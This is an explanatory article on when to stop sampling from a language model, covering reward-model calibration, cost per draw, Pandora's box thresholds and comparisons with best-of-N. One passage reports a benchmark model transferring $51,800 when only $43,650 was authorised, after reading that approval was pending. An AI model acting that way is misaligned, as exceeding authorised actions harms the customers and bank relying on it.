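# When to stop sampling: thresholds for accepting, continuing or abstaining when choosing among generated outputs

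## The decision: draw again, accept or abstain

Optimal stopping is the branch of probability theory that deals with when to stop watching an uncertain process and act. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Hill (2009) gives the examples of ending debugging to release a software product, evacuating before a hurricane, considering job offers and looking for a parking space.

One version of this problem now arises routinely with language models. A model can write many different answers to the same request, because it picks each next word partly at random, and a second program can rate them. Each additional answer takes computing time and may keep the user waiting. So somebody has to set a rule for when to accept the best answer so far, when to generate another, and when to return none.

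### One letter, several drafts

Suppose an airline uses a language model to answer customers' letters, and a customer asks whether it owes her compensation for a flight that arrived four hours late. The model drafts a reply, and a scoring program rates it 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second draft scores 0.48 and a third 0.83. For each draft generated, the airline subtracts 0.02 from the value of the final outcome, measured on the same scale. It can now send the third draft, generate a fourth, or pass the letter to a member of staff. It values passing the letter to staff at 0.40, because staff time is expensive and the customer would have to wait until tomorrow.

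Each draft is a *draw*, one candidate output that the generator produces for a request. The *score*, V, is the number that the scorer gives a draw. The scorer may be a reward model (a neural network trained on people's preferences to output a rating), a suite of tests that runs on generated code, or a judge, usually another language model instructed to grade. *True quality* is how good the reply is for the customer, and the score only estimates it. A fluent letter that cites the wrong regulation might well get 0.83. The *cost per draw*, c, is the cost of generating and scoring one more draw, in the same units as the payoff.

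The airline keeps its drafts on file, so it can still send the first one after reading the third. This is called *recall*. The *horizon* is the maximum number of drafts it allows per letter, such as eight. *Abstaining* means returning no draw and taking the *fallback value*, v₀, which here is 0.40, the value of handing the letter over.

Much of the theory also assumes *independent, identically distributed draws*, meaning draws that come from the same distribution and do not influence one another. Drafts meet this assumption when the model gets the same prompt under the same settings each time and never sees its earlier attempts, which rules out revising a previous draft. Real scores are less evenly spread, but for the arithmetic, suppose too that scores for this letter fall evenly between 0 and 1, so that a draft is as likely to score between 0.2 and 0.3 as between 0.8 and 0.9.

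### The objective

Sending the third draft gives the airline 0.83 minus three times 0.02, or 0.77. Had it gone on to eight drafts and found one at 0.91, it would have ended with 0.75: a better letter and a worse bargain. Nobody knows the scores in advance, so the rule has to do well on average. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, a method for cutting language-model sampling short, set the aim as the expected best score minus the cost of all the draws:

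E[ max(V₁, …, V_K) − c·K ]

K is the number of draws made, which is random because the decision to stop depends on the scores. E is the average over all possible outcomes of the draws. If abstaining is an option, the maximum also includes v₀, and K can be zero.

Money already spent is irrelevant to the decision. After three drafts, the airline has spent 0.06 whatever it does next, so it only needs to compare the cost of continuing with what continuing might add.

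Subtracting costs from scores makes sense only if they share a unit. The classical theory assumes they do, as McMillan and Rothschild (1994) state at the outset of *Search*, their survey of the economics. A shared unit is harder to establish for language models, because reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) point out in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that this makes it unclear what subtracting a waiting cost from a raw score means.

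### Why a fixed number of draws fits badly

A common practice called *best-of-N* avoids the decision by making a fixed number N of draws and returning the one with the highest score. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of N averages N/(N + 1), so the airline can work out what each N would earn it on the compensation letter.

| Drafts (N) | Average best score | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
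| 1 | 0.500 | 0.02 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.04 | 0.627 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.08 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.12 | 0.737 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.16 | 0.729 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.32 | 0.621 |

Six is the best fixed number of drafts, but committing to it is still a poor choice. If the first draft scores 0.95, the other five cost 0.10 and can add at most 0.05. If all six score 0.5 or below, which happens for about one letter in 64, a seventh draft costs 0.02 and has an *expected improvement* (the average amount by which it would beat the best so far, counting no gain as zero) of at least 0.125. The airline should draw again in that case, but best-of-6 stops.

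That example involves only one kind of letter, but requests also differ greatly from one another. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four current models simulated banking jobs, with eight attempts at each. Of the 25 jobs that involved no further conversation with the user, GPT-6.1 Sol completed eight on every attempt, five on none, and twelve on some. With a scorer that always recognised a completed job, one attempt would have been enough for each of the eight easy jobs, making the other 56 attempts unnecessary. The 40 attempts at the five failed jobs produced no completed job either. In total, 96 of the model's 200 attempts added no completed job, not counting repeats on the twelve mixed ones.

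The picture changes with the model. Gemini 4 Argon completed none of the same 25 jobs on all eight attempts, but it completed 19 of them at least once. A single attempt succeeded 38.5% of the time; eight attempts with a perfect scorer would have covered 76% of the jobs. For Sol the same step goes from 55% to 80%. An N tuned for one of these models would not suit the other. (A working bank would also lack Bank-World's grading, which relies on criteria prepared for each job, so these gains are upper limits.)

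The counts don't show whether the five failed jobs were hopeless or just needed more than eight attempts. A job with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt would still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses how success changes with the number of attempts, k. On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. But a benchmark can contain many problems with success rates close to zero, some of which stay unsolved through a very large number of attempts. The benchmark's overall shortfall (the negative logarithm of the average success rate) then shrinks only as a power of k, which is much slower.

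Another draw is justified by a decent chance of something better, which even a hard request doesn't offer if every draft is equally bad. Wan and colleagues observed their method stopping early both when the answers had settled and when they were uniformly poor. A benchmark's reputation for difficulty is also a weak guide to how many draws to make. In *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a controller limited to eight samples used fewer than eight on many of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, but all eight on most of the school-level word problems in GSM8K.

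Distinguishing between requests, even crudely, can save substantial computation. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) describes a system that predicts how much extra computation would help each request and allocates it accordingly. Across programming, mathematics and dialogue tasks, the system cut computation by up to 50% with no loss of quality.

### Where the mathematics comes from

Economists studied this problem long before language models existed. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, considered a buyer who does not know which seller is cheapest. If half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3, the expected lowest price is $2.50 with one quotation, $2.25 with two and $2.125 with three, so each further quotation saves half as much as the last. The buyer should canvass sellers until the cost of another quotation equals its expected saving. This is best-of-N with a well-chosen N.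 Stigler (1984) later remarked that most economists after him preferred sequential analysis, in which the searcher decides after each offer whether to continue. Under standard assumptions, the best sequential policy is to set a reservation price and accept the first offer that meets it. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extended the idea to options that differ from one another. His searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes with different opening fees and different odds, and gives each box its own reservation price. Sampling one model repeatedly on the same prompt is the special case in which all the boxes are alike. A separate line of work began with the secretary problem, solved in the early 1960s, in which an employer can only rank the candidates seen so far and cannot call any of them back.

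The application to language-model sampling dates from 2025. *BEACON* treats generation as sequential search with an unknown distribution of scores, and Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each generation as one of Pandora's boxes. At Google DeepMind, Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box*, used the boxes to decide when a better estimate of a model's value on a given query is worth obtaining. Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Pandora's Box*, analysed the case where several boxes are opened at once, and Jacobson and colleagues added the user's waiting time to the problem.

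### Questions that select the method

Weitzman warned that his rule "does not readily generalize" and listed features of real searches that it leaves out, including lost options, learning during the search, parallel search and a binding time limit. Most of these arise when sampling from a language model, so it helps to settle a few questions before choosing a formula.

Recall, the ability to go back to an earlier draft, depends on the task. Stored text keeps indefinitely, but an agent that books seats or sends emails changes the situation in which its next attempt starts. In the simplest setting, with a known distribution, a constant cost per draw and no limit on draws, McMillan and Rothschild show that the best rule is the same with or without recall, because the searcher never wants to go back to something they turned down. Recall can matter when draws are limited, since someone on the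 eighth and last permitted draft may want the 0.75 they rejected earlier.

The form of the ratings can also make it hard to decide when to stop. If a judge reports only which of two drafts is better, its rankings alone cannot show whether the next improvement will be worth 0.02. Numerical scores can be hard to use too, because a reward model's 3.1 may mean different things on different prompts. A cut-off tuned on one prompt may therefore be useless on another.

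If the airline knows the distribution of scores, it can compute a *threshold* before the first draw. This threshold, also called the reservation value, is the score at which the expected gain from one more draw equals its cost. In practice, as Kalayci and colleagues note, the distribution is implicit in the model's weights and can be accessed only by sampling. The airline could send any of the drafts that scored 0.62, 0.48 and 0.83, but those scores are also its only evidence of what a fourth draft might be like. *BEACON* makes three draws before it can stop.

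Draws can be made one at a time or in batches. With batches, the decision is how many draws to order next, rather than whether to draw again. If a draft takes ten seconds, eight in sequence take eighty, while eight in parallel may take little more than ten. Drawing one at a time uses the fewest draws but can mean a frustratingly long wait. Dughmi and colleagues model this trade-off with a setup cost for each batch and a further cost for each draw in it, and all the scores in a batch become visible together.

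The objective above rewards a high score, whatever the draft's actual quality. Picking the highest score from a larger set also favours drafts that the scorer overrates, so more draws can produce a worse letter. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* warns that when the selection method is weak, extra samples add plausible wrong answers and can lower final accuracy. Wan and colleagues concede that their guarantee of optimality depends on a reward model that measures quality accurately. The scorer's accuracy is probably the first assumption to check, because a stopping rule built on a bad scorer will go wrong however carefully its threshold was computed.

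The remaining question is whether the system may return nothing. In Weitzman's model, Pandora starts with a fallback reward, which she collects if she opens no box or finds nothing better. For the airline, this means that the system withholds a best draft of 0.35 and a person handles the letter instead. This option is most valuable where a bad output does more harm than no output. In one *Bank-World* attempt, Gemini 4 Argon read that a revised approval was still pending and transferred 51,800 dollars anyway, when only 43,650 was authorised. Rupawalla's grading gives that attempt a zero, the lowest mark available. A real bank would have considered it much worse than doing nothing, and a stopping rule can account for that only if its scale extends below the fallback value.

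## Putting quality and cost on one scale

Suppose the airline's best draft so far scores 3.1 on a reward model, and generating another would cost $0.002 and raise the best score by 0.2 on average. To decide whether to generate it, the airline also needs to know how much a 0.2 increase is worth, and with most reward models that value differs from one request to the next.

### Why raw scores do not compare across requests

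Training a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It makes the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B))

A one-unit gap between two answers' scores means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, whether the scores are 3 and 2 or −40 and −41. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves that adding the same constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the ranking of its answers nor the training loss. Training on pairs of answers to the same prompt therefore leaves the overall level of that prompt's scores undetermined.

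Kalayci and colleagues scored 960 responses to each of 100 prompts with the same reward model and found that the median score varied widely from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this variation in six reward models, using answers that people had also rated. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores but practically none of the variance in the human ratings. For five of the six models, a cut-off on the raw score that kept 30% of the answers in one dataset kept 46% to 60% in another.

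Asking a language model to rate answers on a fixed scale doesn't solve this problem. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rated the same answers, about half the variance in their ratings also came from differences between prompts.

The size of a unit also varies between reward models. Jacobson and colleagues found that scores for answers to a single prompt typically had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 on two reward models and 0.005 to 0.01 on a third, so a one-unit difference is ordinary on the first two but enormous on the third.

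Still, a prompt's average score carries some information about quality, because a generator answers some prompts better than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score before picking the top 30% of answers from a large pool. The picked answers became less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, because the subtraction removed useful information along with the arbitrary offset.

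Better training could fix the score levels directly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons between answers to different prompts, and argues that people may label these pairs more accurately because the answers tend to differ more in quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead trained small reward models to match each prompt's average human rating, which raised the helpfulness of the picked answers by about 0.1 points. But someone setting a stopping rule usually has to take the reward model as it is and convert its scores to one of three available scales.

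### Probability of being correct

When a task has a checker, such as a test suite for code, the natural score is the probability that a draw is correct. For every request, one unit of this score is the difference between a wrong answer and a right one.

With a reliable pass/fail checker, the rule is to stop at the first pass and, until then, to draw again if the chance of passing exceeds c. At c = 0.005, another draw is worthwhile on a programming task where one draft in fifty passes, but not on one where one in a thousand does.

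A reward model's score can't be used directly as this probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning on its own and needs a calibration step. One way to calibrate it is to score several hundred answers already known to be right or wrong, then fit a curve from score to the share that were right. This works less well because score levels drift between prompts. A score of 3.1 might mean a 70% chance of being right on average, but 95% on one prompt and 20% on another.

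The scale also counts all errors equally, so a reply that gets the baggage allowance wrong by a kilo scores the same as one that cancels the wrong booking. The probability is only as accurate as the checker, since a weak test suite will pass broken code.

### Percentile within the request

Letters and other open-ended text often have no absolute standard to check against, but a draw can still be compared with the generator's other draws for the same request. Its *percentile*, u, is the share of those draws that would score lower. A draft at 0.9 scores higher than nine in ten of the drafts the model would write for that letter.

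*InfAlign* (2024) explains the advantages of converting scores to percentiles. The conversion keeps the scores in order, and any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the percentiles unchanged, so the arbitrary levels and hundredfold differences in units disappear. The percentiles of fresh draws also fall evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the generator and reward model, as long as ties are rare. Even spacing, which was a simplifying assumption for the compensation letter, then holds by construction. It fails for pass/fail scores because nearly all of them are ties.

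A drawback of the percentile scale is that it treats equal steps in rank as equal steps in value. Moving from the 50th to the 51st percentile counts as much as moving from the 98th to the 99th. If scores follow a bell curve, the upper step covers about eleven times as much score as the middle one. The percentile scale ignores that difference, which may or may not matter to the user.

Percentiles also don't show whether the best draw is any good. If every draft cites the wrong regulation, one of them is still at the 99th percentile. Some reward models learn to recognise unacceptable answers, which matters most when deciding whether to return nothing. Jacobson and colleagues point out that when scores are comparable across prompts, as with a checker, using percentiles optimises a draw's rank among draws for the same request, whereas using the original scores optimises average accuracy.

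The percentile also has to be estimated, because the generator's full distribution is unknown. The direct way is to store the scores of M draws in advance and calculate the fraction that a new draw beats. As *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, this estimate can only be 0, 1/M, 2/M and so on up to 1. With eight stored draws, a new draw that beats them all gets a 1, whether its true percentile is the 90th or the 99th. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to avoid sampling repeatedly for each new prompt, which is to score 64 responses to each training prompt and train two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the mean plus 0.7 standard deviations is roughly the 75th percentile.

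### The Bradley-Terry acceptance rate

Kalayci and colleagues wanted a scale that adapts to each prompt but still takes account of how far apart the scores are. They first choose a benchmark score, κ, which they set at the 99th percentile of the generator's scores for the request. This is roughly what best-of-100 would reach. A draw with score v then has the acceptance rate

A(v) = min( 2e^v / (e^v + e^κ), 1 )

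Without the 2, the fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability that people prefer this draw to one scoring κ. That probability is one half when the draw itself scores κ, so doubling it gives a rate of exactly 1. A draw one unit below κ gets 2 × 0.27, or about 0.54, and a draw two units below gets 0.24. Kalayci and colleagues interpret this rate as the approximate probability that a user would accept the response.

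How this compares with the percentile depends on how widely the scores vary. The table assumes bell-shaped scores with three different standard deviations.

| Percentile of the draw | Acceptance rate, st. dev. 1 | Acceptance rate, st. dev. 0.5 | Acceptance rate, st. dev. 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.988 |
| 90th | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.995 |
| 98th | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 99th | 1 | 1 | 1 |

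With a standard deviation of 1, moving from the 98th to the 99th percentile is worth 0.14, over thirty times as much as moving from the 50th to the 51st. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a middling draft already looks half acceptable, which is reasonable if the drafts really are more alike. The formula breaks down in the last column. The scores of the third reward model that Jacobson and colleagues measured vary about this little, so almost any draft would pass as nearly perfect on its raw scores. Dividing all scores by their typical standard deviation within a prompt avoids this, but then a one-unit gap no longer corresponds to a 73% preference.

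Drafts above κ get no extra credit, so a brilliant draft counts the same as one at the 99th percentile. Like the percentile, the scale doesn't measure absolute quality, because its benchmark comes from the generator's own output. Even a very poor model's best drafts get a rate of 1. The rate is therefore only loosely a probability of acceptance. It uses no data on what users accept, and Jacobson and colleagues describe it as a heuristic.

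κ has to be estimated as well, usually from far fewer than a hundred draws, and errors matter. If the estimate is one unit too low, a draft that should get 0.54 gets 1, and sampling stops early.

### Setting the cost per draw

All three scales run from 0 to 1, so c has the same form on each of them:

c = (cost of one more draw) / (value of going from 0 to 1)

Suppose a draft reply to a baggage enquiry costs $0.002, and the airline would pay $0.40 to replace the worst reply the model might write with the best. Then c = 0.002 / 0.40 = 0.005, so another draft has to improve on the best so far by at least half a percentile point on average to pay for itself. Because c depends only on the ratio, the compensation letter's c of 0.02 could come from drafts at $0.008 each with the same $0.40 difference between worst and best, or from $0.002 drafts with a difference of $0.10.

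The cost of a draw is easier to measure than its quality. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, multiply the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by the provider's price for each. If a million input tokens cost $0.50 and a million output tokens cost $2, a draft with 1,000 tokens in and 600 out costs $0.0017. Scoring it might bring the total to $0.002. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) lists other costs that could be counted, including queue time, hardware depreciation and a share of the cost of training. A stopping rule should count only the costs that one more draw adds, which excludes training. The user's waiting time belongs in c and becomes important once draws come in batches.

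The value of the range takes more judgement. Zellinger and Thomson define a *price of error*, the amount whoever runs the system would pay to avoid one mistake. This is the value of going from 0 to 1 on the probability scale. In their medical diagnosis example, an average malpractice payout is about $500,000, and two thirds of suits involve a genuine error. They put the chance of a suit at one in 100,000 diagnoses and the chance of an error at one in 100. An error then leads to a suit about once in 1,500 cases, so its expected cost is $333. This covers only what the doctor's side pays out, and including the harm to patients who never sue would raise it. Even at $333, a draw costing $0.10 gives a c of 0.0003, so with a reliable checker it would be worth drawing again for a 1-in-1,000 chance of a correct diagnosis.

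On the acceptance scale, the corresponding amount is the value of an accepted response. Kalayci and colleagues set c from 0.0002 to 0.002 when they tested how much value their method earned after subtracting the cost of its draws. If each draw costs $0.002, that range implies that an accepted response is worth between $1 and $10.

The percentile scale runs from the worst to the best draft *for that request*, and the value of that range can vary enormously between requests. If a customer asks when the check-in desk opens, every draft may be fine, and the best may be worth only a cent more than the worst, which makes c 0.2. For a disputed claim, the range might be worth $4, which makes c 0.0005. Jacobson and colleagues argue that percentiles allow the same cost parameters to carry over between language models and reward models, and they found similar savings across 24 combinations of models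 and prompt sets. But they also measured quality in percentiles, so their simulations could not detect whether a percentile was worth more on some requests than on others. An airline that can sort its letters by how much is at stake should probably give each group its own c.

When the values are uncertain, Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of them, because the best choice often stays the same across much of that range.

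### Setting a target instead

Many organisations would struggle to put a dollar value on a better letter but have a fair idea of what is good enough. Kalayci and colleagues offer a variant for this case that doesn't use c and stops once the best draw reaches a chosen acceptance rate, such as 0.9. This variant tended to stop too early unless it used a deliberately high estimate of κ.

Choosing a target still implicitly sets a price on quality. A target is a threshold, so the c that would justify it equals the expected gain from one more draw at that score. With a target at the 90th percentile, one new draw in ten beats it, by five percentile points on average, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, the same c as in the baggage enquiry. A target at the 99th percentile implies a c of 0.00005, a hundred times smaller. If each draft costs $0.002, that target makes sense only if the range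 from worst to best is worth $40.

For acceptance rates, the implied c depends on the spread of the scores. If scores are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, a target of 0.9 requires a draw within 0.2 units of κ. About one draw in 60 meets that requirement, and the implied c is roughly 0.0013. A target of 1 implies a c of zero, because nothing on this scale can improve on 1. Setting that target means treating draws as free until one reaches the benchmark, which takes a hundred draws on average.

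Jacobson and colleagues suggest choosing the cost parameters by experiment. The operator runs the stopping rule on a sample of past requests with many values, plots average quality against the average number of draws and the waiting time, and picks the combination that suits the service. Converting the chosen c back into dollars afterwards helps the operator check whether the figure is reasonable.

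A target also doesn't adjust when prices change. If the cost of a draft rises from $0.002 to $0.02, a rule that accepts only drafts at or above the 90th percentile will still take ten draws per letter on average, and the value it implies for the range rises from $0.40 to $4. An airline that values the range at less than $4 has to lower the target manually.

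## Computing the threshold when the score distribution is known

The airline's three draft replies to the compensation letter scored 0.62, 0.48 and 0.83. Each draft costs 0.02, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A fourth draft would beat 0.83 with probability 0.17, and if it did, the average gain would be 0.085, half the distance from 0.83 to 1. The expected improvement is therefore 0.17 × 0.085, or about 0.014. This is less than 0.02, so the airline should send the third draft. After the first draft, which scored 0.62, the expected improvement was 0.38 × 0.19, or about 0.072, so the airline was right to continue.

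The threshold for the letter is 0.80. At that score, a new draft has a one-in-five chance of being better, and a better draft adds 0.10 on average, so the expected gain of 0.02 equals the cost of another draft.

### The threshold equation

For any distribution of scores, the threshold τ is the number that solves

E[ max(V − τ, 0) ] = c

The left side is the expected improvement from one more draw when the best score so far is τ. It equals the chance of beating τ multiplied by the average margin when that happens. As τ rises, the left side falls towards zero, so every positive cost has exactly one threshold. The rule is to accept the first draw that scores τ or more.

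A formula for the distribution helps but isn't necessary. With a long list of past scores from the same distribution, one can pick a trial value of τ, add up the amounts by which scores exceed it, and divide by the total number of scores. If the result is above c, the trial value is too low. Kalayci and colleagues solve the equation numerically by dividing the distribution into about 5,000 slices, which gives an error under 1%. One processor core can do this more than 100 times a second, so the calculation takes almost no compute compared with generating a draft.

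*House-Hunting Without Second Moments* (Ferguson and Klass, 2010) traces this version of the problem to four papers published in 1960 and 1961. In the standard example, a house seller pays a fixed amount for each offer. The threshold has since been given several names. It is Weitzman's reservation price, the "fair-cap value" in Kalayci and colleagues' work, and the "Gittins index" in Jacobson and colleagues' work.

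### Why looking one draw ahead is enough

The equation compares stopping now with making exactly one more draw. That comparison is enough here because the best score so far never goes down, so if one more draw isn't worthwhile, five more won't be either. If one more draft isn't worth 0.02 to the airline when the best score is 0.83, it won't be worth 0.02 after another draft, when the best is 0.83 or higher. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* covers problems with this property, in which looking one step ahead gives the best rule.

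There is also a short direct proof. Ferguson and Klass give a version of it for a searcher who must take the latest offer, and credit the central idea to David Burdick. The same idea works for a searcher who can return the best of all n draws. For any number v,

max(V₁, …, Vₙ) − c·n ≤ v + the sum over all n draws of [ max(Vᵢ − v, 0) − c ]

The inequality holds because the best draw's excess over v is one of the terms in the sum, and the other excesses can't be negative. When v equals τ, each square bracket averages zero by the definition of τ. By Wald's equation, the sum then averages zero under any stopping rule, just as a gambler can't profit from a fair game by choosing when to leave. So no stopping rule can net more than τ on average.

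The threshold rule nets exactly τ. Every draft it rejects scores below τ and has no excess, so the only excess in the sum comes from the draft it accepts, and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

Partway through sampling, we can decide whether to continue by replacing v with m, the best score so far. If m is at or above τ, each bracket averages zero or less, so no plan for further draws beats stopping. If m is below τ, one more draw gains more on average than it costs. No other information about past draws affects the decision, because the draws are independent and come from a known distribution, so earlier scores don't help predict later ones.

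These arguments rely on limits on how extreme scores can be, which any score between 0 and 1 meets. Ferguson and Klass examined scores with infinite variance. The threshold rule is still the best one there, although the proof needs a broader definition of an average.

### The threshold is also the value of searching

Since the rule nets τ on average, starting the compensation letter from scratch is worth as much to the airline as being given a finished letter that scores 0.80. The airline can therefore use τ to decide whether to draft at all. Passing the letter to staff is worth only 0.40, so drafting is the better choice.

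In the lecture notes *Pandora's Box and Index Policies*, Singla (2022) explains the connection by imagining an investor who offers to pay for every draw in return for whatever part of the prize exceeds a cap. The investor breaks even when the expected excess over the cap equals c, so the fair cap is τ. The searcher then draws for free and keeps at most τ, which they eventually get if draws are unlimited.

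One of Singla's boxes costs 1 to open and has a one-half chance of containing a prize of 4; otherwise it is empty. Its fair cap is 2, because the investor then collects 2 half of the time, which on average equals the cost of opening the box. Someone with an endless supply of such boxes would, on average, open two to find a 4 and finish with 4 − 2 = 2.

The algebra is just as brief. Let p be the chance that a draw reaches τ, so that the search takes 1/p draws on average. Dughmi and colleagues, who apply the calculation to whole batches, subtract the expected cost from the average accepted score:

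E[ V given V ≥ τ ] − c/p = τ + ( E[ max(V − τ, 0) ] − c ) / p = τ

It follows that the average accepted score is τ + c/p.

Recall, the option to return to an earlier draft, doesn't help here because the threshold τ stays constant. A draft that the airline rejected for scoring below τ will still be below τ after the next draft is generated. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on stopping problems, gives the same rule whether or not a seller can return to old offers.

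When the number of drafts is limited, the threshold depends on whether earlier drafts can still be used. Weitzman notes that the threshold is the same for any number of identical boxes, provided that the searcher can go back to one already opened. With a limit of eight, the airline therefore still sends the first draft that scores at least 0.80. For about one letter in six, no draft reaches that score, and the airline sends the best of the eight. It generates 4.2 drafts per letter on average and nets 0.785, slightly less than the 0.80 available without a limit. If earlier drafts were lost, the threshold would have to fall as the limit approached.

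### Four worked distributions

**Evenly spread scores.** A draw beats τ with probability 1 − τ, by (1 − τ)/2 on average, so the equation becomes (1 − τ)²/2 = c and its solution is

τ = 1 − √(2c)

At c = 0.005, the cost in the baggage enquiry, τ is 0.90. One draft in ten reaches this threshold, so the search takes ten drafts on average, at a total cost of 0.05. Accepted drafts score 0.95 on average, which leaves an average net score of 0.90. Percentiles are evenly spread whatever the reward model, so the formula applies to every request scored on the percentile scale. It holds for costs up to one half. Above that, a single draw costs more than the average score, so it isn't worth making.

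The number of drafts per search averages ten but varies widely. One search in ten ends with the first draft, half end by the seventh, and about one in a hundred takes more than 44.

**Exponential scores.** Exponential scores have no upper limit. With a mean of 1, a draw beats τ with probability e^(−τ), so raising τ by 1 makes it about 2.7 times harder to beat. When a draw does beat τ, the margin averages 1, however high τ is. The equation is therefore e^(−τ) = c, which gives τ = ln(1/c). At c = 0.01, the threshold is ln 100, or 4.61. On average, the search takes 100 draws, costs 1 and returns a score of 5.61. For a mean of μ, Kalayci and colleagues' result gives a threshold of μ·ln(μ/c) when c ≤ μ.

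**Bell-shaped scores.** For a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the equation is

φ(τ) − τ·(1 − Φ(τ)) = c

Here φ(τ) is the height of the bell curve at τ, and 1 − Φ(τ) is the share of scores above τ. No formula gives τ directly, but trial and error in a spreadsheet will find it. The left side is 0.056 at τ = 1.2 and 0.046 at τ = 1.3, so for c = 0.05 the solution lies between them, at about 1.26. Roughly 10.5% of draws reach this threshold, so the search takes about 9.6 draws on average and returns an average score of 1.73.

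For another mean and standard deviation, we divide c by the standard deviation, solve the standard equation with that value, then multiply the solution by the standard deviation and add the mean. Suppose a prompt's reward scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the penalty per draw, c, is 0.04 in the same units. Then 0.04/0.8 is 0.05, the standard solution is 1.26, and the threshold is 2 + 0.8 × 1.26, or about 3.0.

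**Pass/fail scores.** A draw is worth 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It beats any τ between 0 and 1 with probability p, by 1 − τ, so

τ = 1 − c/p

This is Weitzman's formula for a box that either contains a prize or is empty, with the prize set to 1. For a programming task where one draft in fifty passes and each draft costs 0.005, τ is 0.75, because it takes fifty attempts on average, which cost 0.25. Any cut-off between 0 and 1 means stopping at the first pass, so τ is useful here for deciding whether to start. If p is below c, τ is negative and no draw is worthwhile. If staff could do the task for a net value of 0.40, τ would have to exceed 0.40 to justify starting. That requires c/p to be below 0.60, so more than one draft in 120 would need to pass.

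### How cost and spread move the threshold

Raising the cost per draw lowers the threshold τ by about the increase times the average number of draws. If the search takes ten draws on average, adding 0.001 to the cost of each lowers τ by about 0.01.

The effect of a higher cost on the number of draws depends on the score distribution. If scores are evenly spread and the cost quadruples from 0.005 to 0.02, τ falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the average number of draws halves from ten to five. If scores are exponential, quadrupling the cost from 0.01 to 0.04 reduces the average from 100 draws to 25.

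Cheaper drafts therefore don't always reduce total spending. If the price of a draft falls by 90%, an airline with evenly spread scores should go from ten drafts to about 32, and its total spending falls by roughly two thirds. With exponentially distributed scores, it should generate ten times as many drafts after the same price cut, so its spending stays the same. With an even longer tail of high scores, spending would rise.

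Greater spread raises the threshold even when the average score stays the same, as Weitzman proved in general. The searcher keeps the high scores and discards the low ones, so extra variation in both directions helps overall. The effect can be large. At c = 0.005, scores spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 give a threshold of 0.68, while scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which have the same mean, give 0.90. For the bell curve, doubling the standard deviation at c = 0.05 raises τ from 1.26 to 3.14.

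Only the upper end of the distribution matters, in fact. Weitzman points out that rearranging scores below the threshold leaves it unchanged. Take the evenly spread scores and replace every one below 0.90 with zero. The generator's average score collapses from 0.50 to 0.095. Yet τ is still 0.90, the search still takes ten draws, and the accepted drafts still average 0.95. A generator's average score is therefore a poor guide to its value when its output will be sampled repeatedly and filtered by a reliable scorer. (With a limit on draws the low scores regain some importance, since the searcher may have to settle for one.)

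### Compared with the best fixed number

The table compares the threshold rule with best-of-N. One column gives the highest net score any fixed N can achieve at the same cost, and the last column gives the N needed to match the threshold rule's average score.

| Scores | Cost per draw | τ, also the net value | Average draws | Average accepted score | Best fixed N and its net value | Fixed N with the same average score |
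|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 0 to 1 | 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 13, netting 0.864 | 19 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 | 5.61 | 100, netting 4.19 | 152 |
| Standard normal | 0.05 | 1.26 | 9.6 | 1.73 | 10, netting 1.04 | 15 |
| Pass/fail, 1 in 50 | 0.005 | 0.75 | 50 | 1 | 69, netting 0.41 | none |

For evenly spread scores, it takes a fixed batch of 19 drafts to match the expected score that the threshold rule reaches with an average of ten sequential drafts. A batch of 19 contains 1.9 drafts on average that score at least 0.90, but the airline can send only one of them. About one batch in seven contains none. The threshold rule avoids both problems because it continues until it finds one such draft, then stops.

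Jacobson and colleagues derive the saving for any N. A threshold rule that averages n draws reaches an average percentile of 1 − 1/(2n), whereas best-of-N reaches N/(N + 1). Setting the two equal gives n = (N + 1)/2, so the share of draws saved is

1/2 − 1/(2N)

At N = 19 this is 47%, and it approaches but never reaches one half as N grows. When quality means percentile within the request, no other method can exceed it, because no stopping rule can reach the same average quality with fewer draws.

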